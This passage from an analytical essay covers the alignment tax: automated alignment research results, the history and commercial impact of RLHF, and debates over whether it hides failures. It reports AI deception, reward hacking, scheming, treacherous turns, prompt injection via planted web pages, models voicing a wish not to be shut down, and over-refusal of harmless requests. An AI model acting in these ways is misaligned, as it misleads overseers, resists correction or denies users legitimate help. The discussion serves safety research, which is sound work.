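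The small-share reply is about averages, and Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn it. Researchers working on a bottleneck contribute more than their share of the headcount, and safety researchers at leading companies may well be working on one. A small technical contribution can also have a much larger effect through investment if it decides whether a product succeeds. The reply is therefore weak evidence about the few projects that matter most, though it is good evidence about a typical one.

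Another reply is that delay may not last. Christiano argues that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt as this stored-up potential, or overhang, was used. He applies the same reasoning to spending, and would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a low starting level leaves more room for spending to jump. He expects such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

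If safety researchers delay AI by two years by withholding a method, and developers later make up eighteen months of that, the world gains six months, but the last stage before dangerous systems passes faster. The extra six months help if safety research is limited by steps that must be done in sequence, but the faster last stage does harm if the most useful research happens then. The overhang argument also depends on developers having unused room to grow. When they already spend close to what they can afford, withholding a safety method leaves them less room to catch up later.

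Christiano believes that most effective safety work will come late, when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous and can study problems such as deception in them directly. On this view, losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because little work to reduce AI risk was going on then. Soares expects very little time to remain by that late stage, because several groups would probably make the same discoveries, the main insights would already be public, companies would be bad at protecting their systems from theft, and excited people would convince themselves that going ahead was fine. Even if thousands of talented researchers joined at that point, he says, they could not speed up the work that has to be done in sequence.

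Christiano also thinks there is something unwise about trying to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. Such lobbying might reduce taxes, but it would make each tax do more damage.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Soares's model assumes that people do the serial thinking. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that AI systems only as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of serial thought would take ten months. That would greatly weaken Soares's argument if AI systems could do conceptual work and people could trust the results. Most of the evidence so far comes from problems with clear scores.

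Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help to build their successors can give alignment researchers the same help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, widened the test to ten problems. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their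 scores and code. The rules barred them from using benchmark data or copying behaviour from a stronger model.

The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

(trained score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve any one benchmark. The best methods produced these results:

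| Problem | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
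| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
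| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They usually reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over in this way.

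For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

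Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether averages or best results are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. In a retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the team calls the human methods "one-shot" and changes its description of the automated methods from "preserving" capabilities to "largely preserving" them.

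Chen and colleagues also tried the agents on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. It used about 2,400 examples, whereas the developers of Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. If this held for alignment in general, it would cut the development tax sharply and bring release dates forward. But Chen and colleagues measured only the ten problems they had optimised for and did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

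### Whether automation helps capabilities as much

The study rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, college-level knowledge or instruction-following. It set no limit on gains, so a method that made the model more capable would have passed. The filter therefore detects a performance tax but not a capabilities externality.

The search method also works for capabilities. A developer could replace the safety benchmarks with coding benchmarks and run much the same loop, and Anthropic has published the code. However, safety research has mostly borrowed from capabilities research. According to *ReSI* (2026), systems that improve themselves in repeated rounds have mainly raised performance on coding and research tasks. One of them, AIDE², rewrites the code of an AI research agent, and each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that it edits in the next round. *ReSI*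 applies a similar loop to safety.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, share Cotton-Barratt's concern that automation may favour capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure. Tests can show that a model writes better code, but a model that looks safer may only be hiding its misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but more serious failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, and researchers would need many long runs to see them. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to continue, but perhaps to improve more slowly than capabilities research.

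Capabilities research will face part of this problem too. Once AI systems can handle tasks that take a week, directly testing whether a new one is better also takes a week or more. Redwood Research gives another reason for optimism. It expects safety work to depend more on thinking and less on computing power than capabilities work does, so safety work should gain more when AI can do more of the thinking. For AI systems that manage their own improvement, Redwood defines a separate tax as the research effort needed to keep them trustworthy relative to the effort needed to make them more capable. It expects this tax to fall as AI labour becomes abundant, though it could exceed 100% before then.

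A simple formula brings out the disagreement. Let research output be

*L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*),

where *L* is labour, *K* is computing power, and *a* is 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for capabilities. If AI multiplies labour by ten and computing power stays fixed, safety output grows 5-fold (10^0.7) and capabilities output doubles (10^0.3). Now suppose that people can verify only a fifth of the AI's safety work and have to discard the rest. Usable safety labour then only doubles, safety output grows 1.6-fold (2^0.7), and capabilities move ahead. Redwood's forecast therefore holds only if people can check or trust a large enough share of the safety work.

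Measurements that could settle this are scarce. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI tools help safety teams as much as other teams, and recommend that companies track the difference. They could use staff surveys and tests of AI systems on both kinds of research task. Randomised trials would give better evidence but take much more effort.

It is also unclear how much automation will speed up either kind of research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence as mixed. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two in the next few years, even if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provide preliminary evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended research on their own. That limits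 capabilities research too, but it may limit safety research more, because capabilities researchers can make a lot of progress on problems where results can be scored.

The most important safety questions may not have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a programme in which each generation of AI systems helps to align the next. Its final product is a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). No benchmark can confirm that estimate before people rely on it. The programme also requires a first generation that is not scheming, which automation cannot provide.

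### Speeding up the skills that alignment needs

Some researchers propose speeding up progress on the skills AI systems lack for automating alignment research. Redwood Research wants systems that people could safely defer to, letting them do nearly all the work of aligning their successors. These systems would have to reason well about confusing conceptual problems, anticipate safety issues and make strategic decisions without quick feedback. Redwood would hand this work over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, since it thinks weaker systems are less likely to scheme. Improving the right skills early would make the handover possible at a lower level of general capability.

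A related argument appears in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, which takes seriously the idea that disaster is most likely to come through "slop", meaning AI work that looks good but is not. If so, the interests of capabilities and alignment researchers partly converge, because both want AI systems to reason more reliably.

Critics of such plans draw the opposite conclusion from that convergence. Poor judgement, weak conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks without a known answer also hold back AI systems in capabilities research, so fixing them would speed up both safety and capabilities work. In a political version of Soares's objection, they add that this would leave less time for work that AI cannot speed up, such as negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power.

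The critics also doubt that research skill is scarcer than trustworthiness. An AI system skilled at alignment research is useful only if people can trust it, and current models still flatter users and act dishonestly. Research skill may improve anyway as companies train larger models, while trustworthiness may not. If that is right, direct work on alignment does at least as much for a safe handover as improving models' research skill, with less risk of speeding up capabilities.

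Another objection is that advocates sometimes make two claims that seem inconsistent. They say that these skills are easy to improve because companies neglect them, and also that outsiders could hardly speed up an industry that has already found the easy improvements. Both can be true only if the skills matter much more to alignment than to capabilities. Philosophy is perhaps the best candidate, since it seems useful for alignment and less useful for building better models. But it is unclear whether a model can become good at philosophy without getting better at open-ended reasoning in general. Training on logic puzzles has already raised models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests.

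## What RLHF did for safety and for commercial AI

People who want to lower the alignment tax and people who fear the side effects of doing so can both cite RLHF as evidence. It began as alignment research and became part of the training behind ChatGPT, which brought language models to a mass public. The events in dispute run from 2015 to early 2023. Developers have since made RLHF one stage in a longer training sequence, which Lambert described in 2025.

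### Why alignment researchers wanted human feedback

In January 2023, Paul Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Since 2015, he had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it towards the actions they rated highly. The alternatives included writing a precise formula for human values or for an idea such as "low impact".

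Christiano expected simple versions of this approach to run into trouble. The consequences of an action can be hard to judge, and a capable system might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it, which researchers call a treacherous turn. He was more interested in possible remedies, such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they could not judge alone, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them.

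Each remedy required a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought this was impractical, so they had little interest in the problems that would follow. He worked on RLHF to get the basic method running and to encourage work on its flaws.

### From simulated robots to summaries

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered having a program stand in for the human judge, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and his colleagues used human feedback to train simulated robots and systems that played Atari games. Five thousand human judgements took about five hours of work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, so researchers could no longer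 assume that human feedback was too expensive to use.

Applying RLHF to language models took longer. A 2017 prototype, built on an older kind of neural network, did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he later estimated was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, hoping to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. In 2018 he started a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, training them to summarize text and to continue it in a chosen style.

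When Irving left, Christiano took over the team. After a 2020 follow-up on summarisation, he thought the method was ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 and Jan Leike succeeded him. The people who turned RLHF into a commercial technique therefore came from the team that had developed it for alignment.

### InstructGPT

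Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the human data, mostly for requests that OpenAI's customers had typed into a test interface. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests with such answers. For another set of about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. The reward model learned from these rankings to give each answer a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

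1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts people will prefer A about 73% of the time. In the last step, the team trained the language model to write answers that scored well.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

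The price was the drop in question-answering and translation scores that Leike gives as an example of a performance tax. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues changed the final training step. In simplified form, the model was now trying to maximise

reward − *β* × drift + *γ* × pretraining fit.

Drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the model at the start of this step. Pretraining fit measures how well the model still predicts the kind of ordinary text GPT-3 learned from. Plain RLHF set *γ* to zero. Setting it to 27.8, and using eight times as many pretraining examples as RLHF practice rounds, reduced the drops in performance on all the affected tests without much change in contractors' preferences. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings to short passages, but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests, DROP and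 SQuAD.

Further training on the old skill repaired the loss better than a stronger penalty on drift from the starting model. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, *β*, to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, DROP and SQuAD scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

The extra computing was small. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) and RLHF used 60, together about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5–20% is higher because it covers more than computing.

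Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique" and good news for adoption. They found that it made models more helpful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size did, and concluded that, for the time being, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This result is awkward for anyone worried about acceleration, because a company that can get the benefit of a much larger model for about 2% more compute has a strong commercial reason to use RLHF, whether or not it cares about alignment.

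In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike says that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and that they probably would have even if OpenAI had spent much more computing power running the base models. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which could impose a tax by making a model refuse legitimate requests. InstructGPT had few such restrictions. Its contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the model usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. InstructGPT is therefore better evidence that training a model to be useful has a low alignment tax than that training it to refuse does.

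### Anthropic's assistants

Anthropic tested whether alignment measures reduce a model's performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefits of modest alignment measures grew with model size, and that the measures did not reduce the performance of large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF with new human feedback every week. The smallest models then did worse on standard language tests, while the large ones improved on almost all of them. The training also combined well with specialised skills such as Python coding and summarising.

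A single figure for RLHF's performance tax would therefore be misleading, because RLHF reduced the performance of small models but improved that of large ones. A safety researcher who tested it only on small models would have overestimated the performance loss and missed most of the capabilities externality.

Bai and colleagues also found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the trained model's distance from its starting point, using the same kind of measure as the drift term in InstructGPT. Doubling the gain therefore took about four times the distance. They studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as well, which *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines inside the reward model.

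### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix the obvious problems in cruder ways. He thought that RLHF was becoming more important, but that it was also becoming more certain that other people would develop it.

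Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He is the critic who said RLHF removed a commercialization bottleneck. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact because he thought it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He doubted that someone else would soon have done the same, because 1.5 years had passed between the two releases and no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap between the releases was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

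Christiano replied that GPT-3 had improved a great deal in the meantime. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its being trained as a conversational assistant for ordinary users and being easy to try. He thought few people had noticed how good language models had become, so a product that made this obvious was bound to attract a lot of attention, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought that supervised training on good conversations would have produced much the same effect.

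Both sides accepted that ChatGPT mattered. They disagreed mainly about how well OpenAI could have done without RLHF, and they looked for evidence in two other products.

### Two versions of GPT-3.5

The closest thing to a direct comparison came from two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to software developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that human reviewers rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and reinforcement learning, much as it had trained InstructGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement.

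Users in the discussion reported different experiences, and none of their comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF. One had tried to have interesting conversations with text-davinci-002, was unimpressed, and thought ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Another, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, had seen the large improvement earlier, between the base model and text-davinci-002. Other commenters noted that OpenAI might have changed the data or other parts of the training between text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT seemed able to keep track of longer conversations.

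The controlled evidence, from the InstructGPT paper, somewhat favours Habryka's view. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a GPT-3 model of the same size that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Contractors who had supplied no training data gave similar rankings. Askell and colleagues had also found that models learned more from ranked comparisons than from imitating good examples.

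But the supervised model in the InstructGPT comparison learned only from the written answers, while InstructGPT also learned from the much larger set of rankings. Some of InstructGPT's advantage may have come from this extra human data. Without RLHF, OpenAI could have used the method behind text-davinci-002, which was a stronger alternative than the supervised model because it also used human ratings. A 73% preference also does not measure how many customers a product would lose by using the less popular model.

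### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile conversations with users. Habryka took it as new evidence. He thought, based on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

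In the exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another participant accepted Gwern's guess but drew a different conclusion. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot, did not, even though both were trained without RLHF. The participant therefore suggested that Microsoft might simply have done the supervised training badly. Habryka accepted that poor data could be the cause, but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft used only more supervised training, Sydney's errors would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

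Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, a weakness ChatGPT did not have. So the two products differed in at least their training method, the quality of their training and their exposure to hostile text. The account of Sydney's training was also a guess. The episode shows that a chatbot can badly embarrass its maker, but not how much RLHF would have helped.

It did suggest how both men could be partly right. A participant guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but is much better at preventing terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by its worst behaviour. Suppose people only slightly prefer one chatbot's ordinary answers to another's, but the first says something outrageous once in a million conversations and the second once in ten thousand. In ten million conversations, the first would do this 10 times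 and the second 1,000 times. Side-by-side tests on ordinary requests would show a modest difference, as Christiano observed, but the company would still find only one of them safe to sell.

If this guess is right, RLHF attracted investment because it reduced bad behaviour. That reduction would then have caused both the safety benefit and the acceleration, and OpenAI could not have had either alone.

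### From dollars to weeks

Christiano's first objection to the $10 billion figure was that if ChatGPT explained that much, so would Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and several other models, and the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. He later pointed out that independent effects add up by their squares, which weakens this objection. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there could be 100 independent influences that each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

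Habryka based his estimate on a guess that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion. He thought market conditions and successful products could move that total by about 50%, and that products accounted for half of this, or $50–125 billion. An effect of $10 billion would be 8–20% of the products' share, which he found reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. After reports that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

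Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted the $10 billion, which was only 2–5% of the total. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that a single-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI forward by 1–4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

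| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment from ChatGPT | Could accept $10 billion, 2–5% of the total | $10 billion, later raised by half |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's impact | Small, since supervised training would have done nearly as well | At least half |
| Time by which the release brought AGI forward | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Time by which Christiano's own work in 2017–2020 brought powerful AI forward | A few days | No figure |

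Most of the gap between Habryka's and Christiano's estimates comes from one multiplier. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, so he counted it three to five times as much, a figure he described as a guess with huge uncertainty. Applied to Christiano's one or two weeks, this gives three to ten weeks. Habryka then added a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more.

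Total AI investment is also uncertain, and a smaller estimate makes ChatGPT look more important. Another participant calculated that one large company would have to hire about 55,000 people to spend $50 billion in a year, and suggested $50 billion as the total for all the major companies. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 20% of the total. Scaling Christiano's conversion linearly would give about eight to ten weeks, within Habryka's range.

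These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF was only one part of it. If half of the effect was due to RLHF, Habryka's figures imply 4–8 weeks. If a tenth was, Christiano's imply one to three days. Neither range accounts for the possibility that someone else would soon have developed the method. Christiano prefers to ask how much money arrived earlier and by how long, because $10 billion that would have arrived a year later anyway matters less than $10 billion that would otherwise never have arrived.

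Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models together sped up AI progress by a few days. He placed himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI at the time, though not the top ten, and guessed that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. For example, 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called this a large acceleration for one person, but not a major downside.

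Habryka was at least as worried about the race that ChatGPT had started as about the estimated weeks, partly because he thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading AI laboratories. Another commenter doubted the race would make regulation harder, arguing that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and that sudden breakthroughs can alarm the public into supporting regulation. An estimate in weeks doesn't account for the race or its effect on regulation.

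### What alignment research gained

Christiano claims several benefits in return. Researchers can more easily persuade others to work on the failures of RLHF once someone has built it and seen it fail. Many of the more ambitious proposals also use the same parts, especially a reward model that learns from an expensive judge. These proposals include debate and recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI systems to help them evaluate the next, more capable ones.

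According to Christiano, RLHF also gave evidence that some problems could wait, because a lot of earlier alignment work was needed only if learning from human feedback took far too much data, and the 2017 experiments needed little. By 2022 researchers had used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books. A person cannot easily check such a summary without reading the book, and Ouyang and colleagues saw this as an early version of a problem that people will face with superhuman AI.

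One reader of Christiano's post argued that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano answered that making something happen sooner, or in a different way, matters a great deal, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. Habryka complained of inconsistency, recalling that people had defended their RLHF work by saying that it would probably not happen without them, which is hard to combine with saying that the acceleration was inevitable.

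The same discount should apply to RLHF's benefits and downsides. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without the alignment team, the benefit to alignment research is two years of earlier access, and the downside is two years of earlier commercial use. The value of that access depends on what researchers did with it. Christiano concedes that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on models much smaller than the largest GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He calls this the most compelling argument against his work's impact, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to smaller models.

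This weakens the case for developing RLHF as early as 2017, though the team still gained experience and OpenAI had a method ready when larger models arrived. By Christiano's estimates, the work also did little harm. By Habryka's, its benefits, which mostly arrived after 2022, would have to outweigh a month or two of lost time and a more crowded race.

### Whether RLHF hides failures

Another objection is that RLHF removes the symptoms of misalignment but leaves the cause. The training rewards answers that look good to the people judging them, so the model may produce more bad answers that look good. Developers who see a well-behaved model may then stop looking for deeper faults.

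InstructGPT gives some support to the first part of this objection. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged over simple questions. The reward model had learned to favour the appearance of humility. The team also measured how toxic the models' continuations of short texts were, using an automatic detector that gives higher scores to more toxic text. These are the scores for the models with 175 billion parameters:

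| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about the same with no instruction, and much worse when told to be offensive. RLHF had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Testing it only with the respectful instruction would have made it look safer than it was. However, the contractors had put helpfulness first, so the result does not show how well RLHF works when the aim is harmlessness.

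Christiano replies that developers can still train models without RLHF and study them. They can also train a model against a deliberately weak judge, then have a stronger judge check its work to see whether the model learns to mislead the weak one. He thinks even a small system that behaved well for a long time and then overpowered its judge would persuade many machine learning researchers. RLHF makes such experiments more realistic. Without it, he says, developers would cover up the same visible problems with cruder fixes, and he sees no reason to think superficial problems would have forced them to look for deep solutions.

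A critic compared these experiments to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano answered that training a weak model against a weak judge does not make an AI takeover more likely. He accepted that some related work carries real risk, such as fine-tuning a model to see how close it is to dangerous abilities, and that researchers tend to underestimate the dangers of their own projects. He therefore supported outside oversight of such work.

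His reply is convincing about the incentives, since ChatGPT's makers were under pressure to sell a product and would probably have used another quick fix if RLHF had not existed. The reply is less convincing about failures that people cannot see. Comparing a weak judge with a strong one reveals deception only while a stronger judge exists. There may be no such judge for a system whose work no person can evaluate, even with AI help, and the objection matters most for these systems.

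Some participants thought that RLHF also creates new dangers, because a model that seeks high ratings may find harmful ways to get them, whereas a model that imitates people has no reason to do things its demonstrators would not do. Christiano agreed that RLHF models would probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even where that harms the raters. But he doubted that RLHF was more dangerous than other ways of making a model equally useful. The evidence cited against RLHF included an Anthropic study in which RLHF-trained models expressed a wish not to be shut down. A commenter pointed out that sufficiently large base models had done much the same, so the study does not show that RLHF was the cause.

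Christiano accepts that the objection would be powerful if learning from human judgement were bound to fail, because most of the benefits he claims would then be illusory. He thinks the arguments for that conclusion make it plausible that a trained system will deceive its overseers, but do not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. He also does not count every improvement to RLHF as alignment progress. The follow-up work he favours includes training models to answer correctly when people cannot easily check the answers, preventing failures too rare to show up in training, and finding cases where a model appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

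## Whether gains in helpfulness count as gains in safety

What RLHF's success implies for safety depends on in what ways it made models more useful. In September 2024, a team from the company AE Studio interpreted that success optimistically in *The case for a negative alignment tax* and urged researchers to look for similar methods.

### Methods that competitors would have to copy

AE Studio regards the commercial pressure to build ever more capable AI as inescapable. It thinks a plan that gives up capability is unrealistic and one that ignores the danger could kill everyone, so a plan has to aim for AI that is highly capable and does not threaten humanity's survival. If the properties that make a system safe also help to make it capable, commercial pressure pushes developers towards safe designs, and nobody has to resist it.

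*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of projects that serve both aims, gives three reasons why the pressure to advance capabilities is hard to slow: researchers habitually judge their work by benchmark scores, they enjoy watching new abilities emerge, and companies compete to build products that earn money. The list is meant to interest capabilities researchers in alignment, partly by noting that alignment work can enable product launches. Critics of lowering the alignment tax would count that effect as a drawback.

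AE Studio's best imaginable case is a technique that is certain to eliminate existential risk and improves capabilities so clearly that nobody could compete to build AGI without it. AE Studio does not claim to have found one. It calls the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic", doubts that RLHF will scale, and thinks it unwise to press ahead with capabilities while no such robust technique exists. It also warns of safetywashing, in which developers present capability gains as safety work, and accepts that a negative tax leaves some trade-offs in place. If developers can now choose between a model that scores 80 and causes 10 serious incidents a year and one that scores 90 and causes 30, a better technique might change the options to 95 with 10 incidents and 105 with 30. The safer model would still score 10 points less.

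The argument also depends on AE Studio comparing its proposal with a world where everyone advances capabilities anyway, without any guarantee of safety. If governments or companies could slow down, AE Studio would also have to compare its proposal with a slowdown, and the extra capability might then be a disadvantage.

### Following instructions and refusing them

Part of AE Studio's evidence is that GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. AE Studio considers this the opposite of what one would expect if there were an alignment tax.

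A reader of the essay replied that turning a base model into an assistant mixes two things. Teaching the model to answer questions makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous. Teaching it not to give dangerous answers makes it less dangerous and slightly less useful. An invented example shows how the two can add up. A developer sends three versions of a model the same 1,000 requests, of which 950 are harmless and 50 are harmful:

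| Version | Harmless requests fulfilled | Harmful requests fulfilled | Total fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones | 741 | 4 | 745 |

Instruction training added 500 fulfilled requests but raised the number of harmful answers from 15 to 40. Refusal training then removed 36 harmful answers, along with 19 harmless ones because the model became too cautious. This reduced fulfilled requests by 55, about 7% of the total, or 2.5% if the developer counts only harmless requests. Refusal training therefore accounts for all of the reduction in harm, and its tax is positive, so a developer who wants only the most useful model would stop at the middle row. Comparing only the top and bottom rows hides this tax, because the final model fulfils 445 more requests and gives 11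 fewer harmful answers than the first, which looks like a large negative tax.

InstructGPT, whose training put helpfulness first, resembles the middle row, since it was more toxic than GPT-3 when someone told it to be offensive.

Gains in helpfulness are still related to alignment. One reader pointed out that an AI that ignores all your instructions is neither useful nor aligned, and a model that understands what people want meets part of the definition of alignment. The same reader described what a positive alignment tax would look like. The base version of GPT-4 would be reluctant to work but would sometimes write professional-looking code, perhaps with a subtle and deliberate backdoor, while the RLHF version would reliably write novice-level code with no backdoors. Base models do not seem to behave like this. Their main fault as assistants is that they continue text when people want an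 answer, so fixing that fault is little evidence about whether the same training would correct a system with harmful aims of its own.

Another reader objected to treating alignment as a trait of the model and preferred to ask what a technique lets AI do to society. Developers can use RLHF to train a moderator that removes spambots or to train spambots that people find convincing, and the reader thought the spambots were easier to build. AE Studio answered that, without techniques like RLHF, leading models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Preventing that is a real benefit, although the reader doubted that this kind of misuse threatens humanity's survival. But the benefit in this example comes from refusal training, so it doesn't show that helpfulness training makes AI safer.

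### Whether developers can take one without the other

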